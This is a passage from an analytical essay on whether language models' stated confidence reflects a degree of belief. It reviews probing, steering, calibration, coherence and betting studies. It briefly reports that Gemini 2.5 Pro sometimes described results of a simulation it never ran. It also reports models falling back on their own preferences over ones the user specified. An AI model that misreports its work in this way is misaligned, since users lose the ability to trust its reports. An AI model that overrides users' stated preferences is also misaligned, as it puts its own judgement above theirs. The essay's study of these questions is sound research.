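Kumaran recognises this and sets out two accounts. On the first, stated confidence is a noisy reading of a single signal about whether the answer is right, and the model abstains when the reading is too low. On the second, stated confidence also contains a separate component that affects whether the model commits but has nothing to do with correctness. To decide between them, he removed from the ratings whatever the token probabilities could predict and tested what was left. He then did the reverse. These are the medians over the eight combinations:

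| What was left | AUROC for being right | AUROC for committing |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, without what token probability explains | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Token probability, without what stated confidence explains | 0.69 | 0.63 |

So the part of stated confidence that token probabilities don't explain correlated with what the model later did, but not with whether it was right. Kumaran argues that this remainder would be noise under the single-signal account and would predict neither, so he prefers the account with a separate component.

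This argument seems to overlook that noise also affects the decision if the model decides by comparing the noisy reading with a threshold, as in the single-signal account. Suppose the evidence supports 70% for each of two answers, but errors make the model 85% confident in one and 55% in the other. With a threshold of 60%, it commits to the first answer and withholds the second. The errors then predict whether the model commits to an answer but not whether the answer is right, as in the table. Kumaran's analysis rules out noise that affects only the written rating, but it can't distinguish a separate commitment component from lasting errors in a single estimate that the model both states and acts on.

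In several of the eight combinations, the remainder was even slightly correlated with wrong answers. Kumaran takes this as further evidence against a single signal, and it shows that the remainder isn't extra information about the truth. But errors can be systematic, and a model that is too confident about familiar subjects could make this kind of mistake.

The pattern also holds for models that write out their reasoning. Kumaran tested four of them, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2, on four sets of questions. Stated confidence predicted commitment better than correctness in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and question set.

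He then probed Gemma 4's internal activations. Right after the answer, before the model received the prompt about committing, a probe could predict the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94. The best AUROC for predicting whether the answer was right was 0.66. At the end of the question, before the model answered, the figures were only 0.68 and 0.53. So most of the information that predicts the decision forms when the model answers.

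Kumaran also steered Gemma 4 while it was deciding whether to abstain. He took the pattern of activations that distinguishes high from low stated confidence and removed everything it shared with the corresponding pattern for token probability. Steering towards low confidence with what remained made the model abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model seldom abstained anyway. Steering with the part specific to token probability also changed how often it abstained, in line with *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026). Kumaran didn't try this in Gemma 3, where the two patterns were too similar to separate cleanly.

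### Belief, or readiness to assert?

If stated confidence reports a degree of belief, it should be more closely tied to behaviour than to the truth. An overconfident man's "90%" is a better predictor of which names he prints than of whether they are right, because he acts on his confidence and has no other access to the truth. Kumaran's title may disappoint the programme writer, who wants to know how likely the name is to be right, but the fourth condition requires some such connection between confidence and behaviour.

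However, the state behind the ratings could also be a readiness to assert the answer. People's readiness to assert something can differ from how strongly they believe it. A press officer may stand by a statement she thinks is probably false, and a careful doctor may keep quiet about a diagnosis she is nearly sure of. Readiness depends on how bad a mistake would be as well as on the degree of belief, and a change in the consequences of a mistake shouldn't change the degree of belief.

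A researcher could separate degree of belief from readiness to assert by varying the stakes. Before asking how sure a model is, she could tell it in some conversations that a wrong name would do little harm and in others that it would ruin a concert programme. If the model states a lower figure when the stakes are high, the figure at least partly reflects readiness to assert. If the figure stays the same and the model only withholds more answers, the figure looks more like a degree of belief. Kumaran's experiment couldn't separate the two, because his models rated their confidence before he mentioned any consequences.

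A third possibility is learned caution. Post-training may teach a model to hold back on certain kinds of question, such as those about living people, however much it knows. The model would then both rate its answers on these subjects low and withhold them. Kumaran similarly suggests that training may reward signals that regulate caution without tying them to correctness. He found that the link with commitment persisted after he controlled for question difficulty, but this doesn't rule out learned caution, because a model can be cautious about a subject that isn't difficult.

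It is also unclear whether the state is graded. Along the direction in Gemma 4's activations that best predicted whether it would withhold an answer, the answers fell into two clusters. The smaller cluster contained about 16% of the answers, close to the roughly 15% that the model withheld. A state with only two values would be more like a decision already made than a degree of belief. But training a probe to tell two groups apart selects the direction that separates them most, so the probe may exaggerate the gap.

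Kumaran's results fit a degree of belief about as well as they fit the alternatives. The same state seems to influence both the model's stated confidence and what it does. But a single choice between committing and abstaining is a narrow basis for calling the state a belief. The state would also have to meet requirements such as coherence, which the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein include in "Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs" (2024).

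### Why the figures come out high

Even if a figure depends on a graded state, something else may push it upwards. *Wired for Overconfidence* looked for the source in two small open models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. The study took questions that a model had answered wrongly but confidently and replaced the wrong answer in the prompt with the right one. It kept the cases in which this shifted the model towards lower figures, and traced the difference to particular components of the network.

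Most of the components that mattered to the models' preference for high figures were in the middle and late layers. When the researchers cut the 3,000 most important connections, less than 0.6% of the total, the preference fell by 74% to 79%. In Qwen, eight of the ten most important components for one set of questions were also among the top ten for both other sets. So the preference seems to be general, not a response to particular subjects.

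The researchers then counteracted these components while the models rated all their answers to a set of trivia questions. The calibration error fell from 0.49 to 0.11 in Qwen and from 0.57 to 0.02 in Llama. Much of this improvement probably came from lowering all the figures at once, since Llama's lowest error came from overwriting ten components with the same average values for every question. The lower error therefore doesn't show that the figures separate right answers from wrong ones much better than before.

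The components also responded to whichever answer the model had given, largely regardless of whether it was right. The researchers suggest that the components impose a default of high confidence that is poorly coordinated with the parts of the network that deal with facts. This would be a serious problem for the second condition if nothing else affected the figures, but the researchers describe the components as only part of a larger system. Figures pushed up by a constant amount could still depend on the model's degree of belief, so such a push would mainly violate the third condition.

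Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, report evidence that models represent their chance of answering correctly separately from the confidence they state. They had three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer each question 50 times and trained a probe to predict the share of right answers. In Qwen2.5-7B, its predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with the actual share. They trained a second probe to predict the model's stated confidence. Each probe corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations. The cosine similarity between the two directions, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite, was below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model "knows" when it is likely to be wrong but fails to express this.

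Two directions at right angles can still carry related information. On a graph, the axes for height and weight are at right angles, but taller people still tend to be heavier. Also, Miao and Ungar trained the accuracy probe on prompts that asked only for an answer, and the confidence probe on prompts that asked only how sure the model was that it could answer. Both probes used activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had answered. The DeepMind researchers found that confidence in an answer forms just after it, so Miao and Ungar may have measured too early. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), the models' stated confidence was usually better calibrated after answering than before, though only modestly, which fits this explanation.

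Another of their results is harder to explain away. They computed the difference in average activations between high-confidence and low-confidence questions, and the same difference between questions that the model usually got right and usually got wrong. The cosine similarity between these two differences reached 0.26 when the model only had to rate its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when it had to answer and rate in the same reply. In these small models, the activation pattern associated with high stated confidence could be largely opposite to the one associated with being right.

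Miao and Ungar could nevertheless control the stated figures by steering. Llama's average stated confidence on trivia questions was 48%, which they could lower to 18% or raise to 88%. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) reports a similar effect on words in Qwen3-4B. Strengthening 20 internal features associated with uncertainty corrected about 94% of the cases where the model had used a confident expression but an uncertain one was right. Such steering shows that a graded state controls the stated confidence, but not that this state normally tracks how good the model's answer is.

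### The evidence for one answer over another

Since stated confidence and token probability differ, we might ask whether token probability has a better claim to be the model's degree of belief. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, tested what it represents in simple choices. In one task, a model looked at two patches and chose the one with the higher contrast. They measured the difference $d$ between the raw scores of the two answers, $d = x_A - x_B$. At a temperature of 1, leaving out all other tokens, this gives answer A a probability of

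$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}},$$

which is 0.5 when $d$ is 0 and about 0.88 when it is 2.

A large $d$ might mean that the model has strong evidence for A, or just a bias towards A. A test borrowed from research on decisions in animals can help distinguish the two. When the difference in contrast is large and the model chooses correctly, $d$ should be large. When the model chooses wrongly despite this difference, some irrelevant detail of the picture must have misled it. Details that are just misleading enough are more common than far more misleading ones, so the wrong answer should win by a small margin. As the task gets easier, the size of $d$ should therefore increase for right answers and decrease for wrong ones. A mere bias would not normally produce this pattern.

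The pattern appeared in Qwen 2.5 7B, two open Gemma models with 12 billion parameters and Gemini 3 Flash, with one exception among the combinations of model and task. It also appeared when Qwen and the older Gemma model compared the populations of two cities from memory, although Qwen was right only 62% of the time. It was missing when Qwen and Gemini answered questions about blurred pictures of more complex scenes. In that task, $d$ still helped predict whether an answer was right, but nobody knows what pattern a good measure of evidence should produce there.

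Qwen could also use this signal. Kumaran and colleagues told it to withhold its answer about contrast unless it thought the answer was at least 60% likely to be right. It withheld 88% of its answers, mostly those with a small $d$, and nearly all the answers it gave were right. But 91% of the withheld answers were also right, so it should have given almost all of them. Qwen ranked its answers well but did not apply the 60% threshold as a person would.

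So in simple choices, a model can have a graded state that responds to evidence and affects what it does, as the first and fourth conditions require. But when someone asks how sure it is, the model doesn't report this state. According to *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), even telling a model to reflect its internal probabilities doesn't by itself make its stated confidence follow them. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that in all 24 cases tested, the likelihood of the model's answer typically rose after one kind of follow-up message, while its stated confidence did not.

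Kumaran and colleagues suggest that token probability reflects the evidence behind the choice, and that stated confidence comes from a later evaluation of the answer. Similarly, the colleague may feel strongly drawn to "Smetana" and then begin to doubt it when he looks at what he has written. We would usually say that he believes his considered view, if he acts on it. In Gemma 4, steering along either state changed how often the model withheld its answer. When the two disagree, the model may not have a single degree of belief.

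### Models that reason in writing

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that text may show the basis for the stated probability. Podolak and Verma (2025) tested this in *Read Your Own Mind* with an open 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They asked it 270 questions and controlled how much it wrote before answering. To make it continue, they added "Wait" whenever it was about to stop.

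Without reasoning, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56, hardly better than guessing. With a few hundred tokens of reasoning, this rose to about 0.80. On questions about facts, longer reasoning made its confidence more informative even though its accuracy didn't improve, so the gain there didn't come from finding more right answers.

Podolak and Verma then gave DeepSeek's reasoning alone to another model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, had it predict the final answer, and used the spread of its predictions as a measure of uncertainty. With about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, this measure separated DeepSeek's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.85 for DeepSeek's own stated confidence. Podolak and Verma conclude that DeepSeek has no hidden measure of uncertainty to draw on, and that its stated confidence summarises the alternatives mentioned in its reasoning.

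The equal reliability is striking, but the conclusion is too strong. The two measures had a correlation of only 0.57, so they often disagreed about particular answers. GPT-4o-mini may also have been able to answer some of the questions itself. Gemma's ratings had an AUROC of 0.71 without written reasoning, so DeepSeek's poor result without reasoning doesn't hold for all models.

The experiment does count against the idea that DeepSeek has special access to its own confidence, because DeepSeek hardly did better than the other model. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* uses this kind of comparison as its test. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) lists special access as one condition for introspection and a computation about the model's own processing as another. But reporting a degree of belief doesn't require special access to it. If the colleague thinks aloud for ten minutes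 about Smetana and Dvořák, the programme writer can probably guess how sure he is. When he then says "70%", he is still reporting the degree of belief he formed by thinking aloud.

A model's confidence does not always form during its written reasoning. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied models that Eternis, one of the companies behind the paper, had trained to forecast events from news articles. When a 32-billion-parameter model had to answer before reasoning, it mostly gave the same answer and confidence as it would have after reasoning. Forecasting may differ from trivia here because the forecasting model already had its evidence in the news articles, whereas DeepSeek had to recall its evidence as it wrote.

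Sarfati and colleagues also removed articles one at a time from the prompts of a smaller model with 8 billion parameters. In 23% of the cases where this had a large effect on the forecast, the written reasoning didn't change to match. Probes of the model's activations tracked the changes in its forecasts much better than the reasoning did. The probes were also better calibrated than the model's stated confidence, but the researchers had given them an advantage by training them on the right answers. Readers can therefore learn something about how sure such a model is from its reasoning, but can't rely on the reasoning to include the evidence that made it sure.

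## Do models' stated probabilities fit together and guide what they do?

The programme writer can ask a model how likely it is that Smetana composed *The Bartered Bride*, how likely it is that he didn't, and whether she should print his name without checking. If one degree of belief underlies all the answers, they should be consistent with each other and with what the model does when it has a choice.

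### Which figures fit together

Probability theory limits which probabilities are consistent with each other, but it doesn't determine how likely it is that Smetana composed the opera. The probabilities of a proposition and its negation add up to 1. A conjunction is no more likely than either of its parts, so "Smetana composed it, for a theatre in Prague" can't be more likely than "Smetana composed it". When we get new evidence, Bayes' rule has us multiply the old odds by how many times more likely the evidence is if the proposition is true than if it is false.

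Suppose a model gives 60% for Smetana, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. The programme writer then finds an old catalogue that names him. The model says that the catalogue would name him with a probability of 90% if he composed the opera and 20% if he didn't. The evidence is 4.5 times likelier if he did, so the new odds are 6.75 to 1:

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.9}{0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.54}{0.62} \approx 0.87$$

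If the model sees the catalogue and writes "70%", its four figures don't fit together, though the check can't show which of them is at fault. (Anyone who bets on such figures risks a sure loss, as the betting tradition pointed out.)

Earlier models often broke these rules. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested them with identities, which are equations that coherent probabilities must satisfy. For example, if a model gives 50% for rain, 40% for wind and 30% for both, it should give 60% for at least one of them. The models' figures often failed these tests, in ways that resemble people's errors. When Zhu and Griffiths repeated a question, the models' answers varied most for events rated near the middle of the scale, as people's answers do.

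Random variation alone produces some incoherence. Suppose a model's figures for a proposition and its negation average 60% and 40%, and each varies independently between conversations with a standard deviation of 5 points. Their sum then has a standard deviation of about 7 points, so totals of 93% or 107% would be common even though the averages add up to 100%.

### One conversation or several

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models for probabilities of future events, such as the film *Spider-Man: Beyond the Spider-Verse* scoring 95% or higher on a review site. They checked whether probabilities that should add up to 1 did, whether the models ever gave a narrower event a higher probability than a broader one, and whether the models gave two descriptions of the same event the same probability. They used ten sets of events for each check.

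When Filbry and colleagues asked about each event in a separate conversation, almost every model broke every rule in more than half of the sets. When they asked about all the events in one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules in 10% of the sets and Gemma 4 31B in one set out of 30. They conclude that the models can apply the rules but lack a common representation that persists across conversations.

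If that is right, it counts against the view that stated probabilities report a lasting degree of belief. But the result may be less serious than it sounds, because the number of violations doesn't show how large they are. A model is open to a sure loss whether its probabilities for a proposition and its negation add up to 101% or 140%. A model that had a steady estimate but reported it with a little noise would also break the rules often.

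The good results within one conversation are also hard to interpret. A model that has written "60%" for rain can get "40%" for no rain by subtraction, even if it made up the first figure. Coherence within a conversation therefore mostly shows that the model knows the rules of probability. Agreement between separate conversations would be better evidence that the answers come from a common state, and the average size of the gaps between answers would be more informative than the number of violations.

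### How models respond to evidence

Filbry and colleagues also tested Bayes' rule, using invented classes of protein. The prompt gave the model every probability it needed to calculate the correct answer. Without written reasoning, the models' answers were far off after only a few experiments. With reasoning, recent models came close to the exact figures. A harder version required a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for one but had no way to run it, and sometimes reported results from a simulation that had never been run. When Filbry and colleagues let it run code, it wrote a suitable program and got nearly the right answer.

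This shows that models can calculate, but not much about what they believe, since the prompt supplied all the numbers. A second test, based on the game of twenty questions, comes closer to measuring belief. The model had to guess an animal, and Filbry and colleagues worked out what its probabilities should be from its own judgements of how likely each answer was for each animal. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B was mostly consistent with its own judgements for up to ten questions, but no model achieved this without reasoning.

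In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways for a model to take evidence into account. Some gave nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to use a learned rule of thumb. The rule of thumb often led to better results on the final task than exact Bayesian calculation. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is inaccurate.

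In the catalogue example, suppose the catalogue is careless and would name Smetana half the time even if somebody else had composed the opera. Replacing 0.2 with 0.5 in the calculation gives 0.73, so the model's "70%" would then be nearly right and its mistake would be the 20%. A figure that breaks Bayes' rule may therefore be more accurate than the figures it conflicts with. It might also be a better report of what the model believes, if the model can judge how likely Smetana is but has no settled view about catalogues.

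Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o different kinds of evidence along with ordinary questions. These are GPT-4o's results on 200 science questions:

| Evidence in the prompt | Average stated confidence | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 73.0% |
| Supports the right answer | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| Conflicts with the right answer | 87.5% | 67.5% |
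| Some of each | 97.7% | 90.5% |
| Irrelevant | 86.1% | 70.0% |

Supporting evidence raised the models' stated confidence, as it should. But irrelevant evidence, which should leave a degree of belief unchanged, lowered stated confidence slightly more than conflicting evidence did. Kim and colleagues conclude that the models follow Bayesian principles for true evidence but not consistently for other kinds.

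This comparison is flawed because Bayes' rule concerns the probability of one fixed proposition, and these averages are of the model's confidence in whatever answer it gave. In one of the paper's illustrations, a passage claims that animal cells convert food into energy with chloroplasts, and the model answers "chloroplasts" with a confidence of 0.8. Without the passage it might have answered "mitochondria" with 0.9. Its confidence in mitochondria must then have fallen to 0.2 or less, but the average would fall only from 0.9 to 0.8. On a set of mathematics problems, conflicting evidence even raised GPT-3.5's average confidence from 74% to 93% while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%, as one would expect if it had adopted the wrong solutions. To test Bayes' rule, a researcher would have to ask about the same answer before and after the evidence.

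*BayesBench* (Samanta, 2026) tested seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Larger models were better at accumulating evidence and inferring what produced it, but this did not reliably improve their predictions of the outcome.

### Do the rules apply to models at all?

Incoherence counts against a model's figures only if they were supposed to be coherent. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) point out that contradictory beliefs make a person irrational, but standards of rationality don't apply to a toaster. They think these standards also don't apply to a model that has only learned to predict text. The text it learned from contains contradictions, so its training may have required it to give a high probability both to a claim and to its denial.

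Hofweber and colleagues argue that this changes if post-training rewards truthful answers, because the model's internal states then have the job of being true. A theorem by the philosopher James Joyce gives such a model a reason to be coherent. Suppose it has a credence of 0.6 that Smetana composed the opera and 0.6 that he didn't. Whichever is true, the total squared error is

$$0.4^2 + 0.6^2 = 0.52.$$

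If both credences were 0.5, the total would be 0.50 in either case. The model could therefore get closer to the truth without learning anything about opera. Joyce proved a similar result for any credences that break the rules of probability.

The argument depends on post-training aiming at truth. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that human raters can only reward what they believe to be true, and that this may not connect training closely enough to the truth. They also deny that Bayes' rule is a norm for present models, since it is unclear what counts as evidence for something that doesn't perceive the world. That seems too strict, because if the programme writer pastes the catalogue entry into the conversation, the model gets much the same evidence as a colleague who reads it.

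Even where the norms apply, it is hard to tell why a model breaks them. It may be reasoning badly or have learned faithfully from incoherent text. Hofweber and colleagues trained a new model on partly artificial text whose incoherence they could control, and the model's probabilities tracked how incoherent the text was. The researchers see this as a sign that rational norms have some effect, but a sceptic could equally call it successful imitation.

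People's probability judgments can be incoherent too. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told participants about a woman who had been politically active as a student. Most thought it more likely that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Few would conclude from this that the participants had no degrees of belief about her. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin et al., 2026) makes the same point about models, that a decision maker can truthfully hold beliefs that are not fully consistent.

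This is a fair reply to anyone who demands perfect coherence. But we already know that people have degrees of belief, partly because we see them act on what they say. If someone takes an umbrella when he says rain is 80% likely and leaves it at home when he says 10%, we don't much mind that his probabilities for rain and no rain add up to 105%. So incoherence is easier to excuse in a model whose stated probabilities guide what it does.

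### Saying one thing and doing another

Models' stated probabilities don't always guide what they do. According to *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), Arka Pal and colleagues found in 2025 that well-calibrated statements of uncertainty do not necessarily lead to consistent actions. The subtitle of their paper, "Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough", states more bluntly that models' confidence doesn't match their actions.

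Yamin and colleagues developed a test for such a gap. Suppose a model states a 30% probability of heart disease for each of 100 patients but recommends treatment for only half of them. If the patients it would treat turn out to have the disease more often than the others, its decisions must have used information not reflected in the 30%, so the stated figure can't be the whole belief it acted on. Taking the decisions into account improved prediction by about 15% on average for a Llama model and by 5% to 6% for a GPT model at two settings, though one of the GPT improvements could have been due to chance.

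A gap of this kind can arise from rounding, even if the model is sincere. If a model is 27% sure about one patient and 33% sure about another, but says 30% for both, its decisions will reflect a difference that its stated figures leave out. Since models use only a few round numbers, we should expect some gap of this kind.

A model's preferences can also cause a mismatch between its stated probability and its choice. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* describes further work by Yamin and colleagues in which models tended to fall back on their own preferences when a user specified different ones. If a model says "40%" and still recommends a test that makes sense only above 50%, it may think that missing an illness is worse than the user said. We can infer a model's degree of belief from its choice only if we know what it was trying to achieve.

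### Declining to answer

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* studies how models choose whether to answer a question. Four models, including GPT-4o and a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, first answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each. The researchers recorded the token probability of each answer and separately asked the models for a confidence rating. They then gave the models the same questions with a fifth option, to decline to answer.

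Models mostly declined the questions on which they had been less confident. Confidence had about ten times the effect of other factors, such as the question's topic and wording. In all four models, the stated rating also helped predict which questions the model would decline, even after the researchers controlled for token probability, although the ratings were worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. Kumaran's study of commitment, described earlier, found the same pattern.

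However, declining to answer in this experiment was similar to making another statement. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option and instructed the model to choose the fifth option if it saw no clearly correct answer. Choosing it was therefore close to saying "I doubt all four", and two expressions of doubt may agree even if neither guides anything else the model does.

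The researchers also steered Gemma 3 27B towards high confidence, which made it decline to answer less often. This isn't strong evidence that confidence causes the choice, because of how they chose the steering direction. They compared questions on which the model strongly preferred its best answer to declining with questions on which the preference was slight. The resulting direction may partly represent a reluctance to decline, which could itself explain why the model declined less.

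In the last part of the study, the researchers told the models to decline to answer whenever their confidence was below a given threshold, and varied the threshold. They conclude that the models used their confidence to follow this instruction. A habit of declining hard questions would not explain a change in how often the models declined, because the questions stayed the same.

### Play money

*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) reports a small pilot study in which three models, Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max Thinking, predicted whether six other models would answer 100 mathematics and logic questions correctly. In one condition, they only made the predictions. In the other, each started with a million units of an invented currency and bet between 1 and 100,000 units on each prediction at even odds.

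The models predicted correctly 81.5% of the time when they bet and 79.1% when they didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the size of the stakes was informative:

| Stake | Bets | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| More than 40,000 | 170 | 98.8% |

Part of this pattern probably comes from the study's design. The models made 150 predictions in each of four rounds and learned the results after every round. In the first round, they could stake at most about 6,700 units per prediction on average. By the last, their winnings had raised this to about 29,000. Their accuracy also rose, from 75% to 87%, so larger bets would have been right somewhat more often even if the models had staked the same amount on every prediction within a round. But that can't explain why the largest bets were right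 99% of the time, well above the accuracy in any round.

The amount a model bets can therefore give information about its confidence that a yes or no answer leaves out. The models never stated probabilities, so the study can't show whether their bets would agree with them.

### Sixteen answers and one number

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested statements and choices together on a much larger scale. They asked whether one number per case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, can predict everything the model says and does about that case.

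The model judged three kinds of case. In the first, it read details such as a patient's age and blood pressure history, and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which the players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf, and judged one of the players. In the third, it read about a social science experiment and judged which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

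There were 500 cases of each kind, and every model gave 16 outputs for each case. One was a probability, and two more were answers on five-point scales of likelihood. The other thirteen were decisions, such as whether to screen the patient or vote against the player. One of these was a plain decision, and the other twelve came in matched sets of three. In one such set, the model has to decide about a patient whose probability of disease is $p$:

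| Version | What the prompt specifies | When to act |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Screen if the probability is at least 33.3% | $p \ge 1/3$ |
| Bet | Win 2 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 if not | $2p > 1-p$ |
| Costs | Missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm | $2p > 1-p$ |

The last two conditions both reduce to $p > 1/3$, so a model that chooses only to maximize expected points or minimize expected costs should make the same choice in all three versions (ignoring an exact tie). If its degree of belief that the patient has the disease is 40%, it should screen the patient in the first version, accept the bet in the second, which gains $2 \times 0.4 - 0.6 = 0.2$ points on average, and screen the patient in the third. The other sets used ratios of 4, 9 and 19, which correspond to thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%.

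Smolin and Wilder call the inferred number $z$. They assume that the probability of a given decision rises with $z$ in a simple way:

$$\ln\frac{\Pr(\text{act})}{1-\Pr(\text{act})} = \alpha + \beta \ln\frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad \beta > 0$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe the type of decision and are the same for every patient. If $\beta$ is 3 and $\alpha$ is about 2.08, the model acts half the time when $z$ is 1/3, 89% of the time when $z$ is 0.5, and 11% of the time when $z$ is 0.2. A larger $\beta$ would make the change at the threshold sharper.

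This restriction matters because a single number could encode any pattern of behaviour if the rule for decoding it were complicated enough. With a simple rule, the number has to behave like a degree of belief. Smolin and Wilder estimated the rule from some cases. In new cases, they inferred $z$ from the model's answers about probability and used it to predict the model's decisions. They then inferred $z$ from the decisions and used it to predict the answers.

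For the most capable models, the predictions put two cases with different outcomes in the right order between 80% and 95% of the time. The predictions remained accurate on a version of the decision, or a kind of case, that Smolin and Wilder had not used to estimate the rule. Allowing two numbers per case instead of one made practically no difference. Less capable models were much less predictable.

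They then asked how much of this predictive performance a single stated probability could achieve. Suppose that all the other outputs together put 90% of pairs in the right order and the stated probability alone puts 87% in the right order. Guessing would get 50%, so the stated probability achieves 37 of the 40 percentage points gained over guessing, or about 93%. For the best models, the real figure was above 90%. If the programme writer wanted to predict what such a model would do about a patient, she could ask it for a probability.

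Weaker models gave different answers to equivalent versions of a decision, often requiring a higher $z$ to accept a bet than to screen a patient at the same nominal threshold. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models that Smolin and Wilder examine in detail, came closest to following its instructions, and its answers hardly changed with the wording. Reluctance to bet may just be a dislike of risk, so Smolin and Wilder don't call the weaker models' shifts irrational. They suggest that even these models have something like degrees of belief, but not in the form of probabilities. Such a model's figures could still be useful to a researcher, but they would mislead a reader who took "33%" literally.

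These results seem to conflict with the frequent incoherence that Filbry and colleagues found across conversations, perhaps partly because the two studies tested different models, but also because they measured different things. A model that gives 60% for one event and 45% for its negation is incoherent, because the two should add up to 100%. But if it also gives 80% for a likelier event and 25% for that event's negation, its figures still rank the two events correctly, and its decisions may be easy to predict.

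### Same patient, different reasoning

Smolin and Wilder's main result has a less interesting possible explanation. An elderly patient with diabetes is more likely to have kidney disease than a healthy young one, a link that medical texts describe in many ways. If the model had separate habits for writing probabilities, recommending screening and accepting bets, and each responded to age and diabetes, its outputs would line up across patients even without a common degree of belief.

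One of their further experiments helps to rule this out. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason in writing about each case five times without giving a number. They then started five separate continuations from each piece of reasoning and asked for a probability in each. With 30 cases of each kind, this produced 750 probabilities per model for each kind of case.

The reasoning typically accounted for about half of the variation in a model's probabilities for the same case. For example, a model might consistently give figures near 20% when continuing from one piece of reasoning and near 40% when continuing from another. The patient is the same, so age can't explain the difference.

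For each case, Smolin and Wilder also collected all 16 outputs after each of 20 pieces of reasoning. A model's decisions and probabilities predicted each other better when both followed the same piece of reasoning than when they followed different ones. So when the reasoning makes a model surer, its statements and choices tend to change together. Separate habits that respond only to facts about the patient wouldn't produce this pattern. The habits might all respond to a sentence in the reasoning, such as "this looks unlikely", but then the model has at least formed a view in writing that affects both its statements and its choices.

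If half the variation in the experiment depends on how the reasoning happened to go, a stated probability reports at best the degree of belief that the model reached in that conversation. A model that gives 60% for an event in one conversation and 55% for its negation in another may be accurately reporting where its reasoning ended up each time, rather than reporting one incoherent belief. But answers after different reasoning still helped to predict one another, so conversations with the same model have a good deal in common.

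The models judged a patient or a game from information in the prompt, whereas the programme writer asks how sure a model is of its own answer, which it has recalled from training. Models tend to state more confidence in answers presented as their own, so a model may give her an inflated "90%" for Smetana even if its "40%" for a patient is a good guide to its decisions.

### Does being predictable amount to believing?

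According to the version of interpretationism that Smolin and Wilder take from Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. If this is right, the most capable models have degrees of belief about patients and werewolves, and their stated probabilities are good reports of them. It is less clear whether weaker models have degrees of belief, and there may be no precise point at which prediction becomes good enough.

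Interpretationism fits how we treat people, since we attribute beliefs to them without examining their brains. It also requires that we predict someone's behaviour from what they believe and want. We could predict that a colleague will arrive at nine just because he always does, but that wouldn't tell us what he believes about the time. Smolin and Wilder's simple rule is meant to capture this requirement, because it lets a decision depend only on the inferred degree of belief and on how the model treats that type of decision.

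In the paper mentioned earlier, Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein go further and propose four standards for calling a representation inside the model a belief. It should be accurate on subjects where we expect the model to be well informed. It should be coherent, meaning consistent across logically related statements. It should be uniform, meaning the same kind of representation should work across different subjects. And the model should use it to produce its outputs.

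Smolin and Wilder's $z$ does fairly well on uniformity, since the same rule worked for patients, games and experiments. Its coherence is less certain, because none of their 16 outputs concerned a negation or a conjunction. Use is the hardest standard to meet, because they infer $z$ from the outputs. They can therefore show that the outputs behave as if a single number produced them, but not that anything in the model corresponds to that number.

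Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic can accept all their results and still deny that models believe anything. The sceptic argues that attributing a belief to something can help us predict its behaviour even if it doesn't have that belief. For example, an insurance office could employ sixteen clerks who never meet. Each applicant's file contains a risk score calculated by a formula. Each clerk makes a different decision, such as what premium to set or whether to ask for a medical examination, by following a rule that depends on the score. We could predict all sixteen decisions about an applicant from that one number, though no clerk has any opinion about the applicant's health.

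An interpretationist might answer that the office as a whole has a degree of belief, even if no clerk does. That sounds strange, perhaps only because the office does so little with the score. It can't explain the score, revise it when the applicant objects, or use it to answer questions its rules don't cover. A model can do some of these things. The inferred degree of belief also predicted choices in versions of the decision that Smolin and Wilder hadn't used to estimate their rule, which suggests that it isn't tied to a fixed list of uses.

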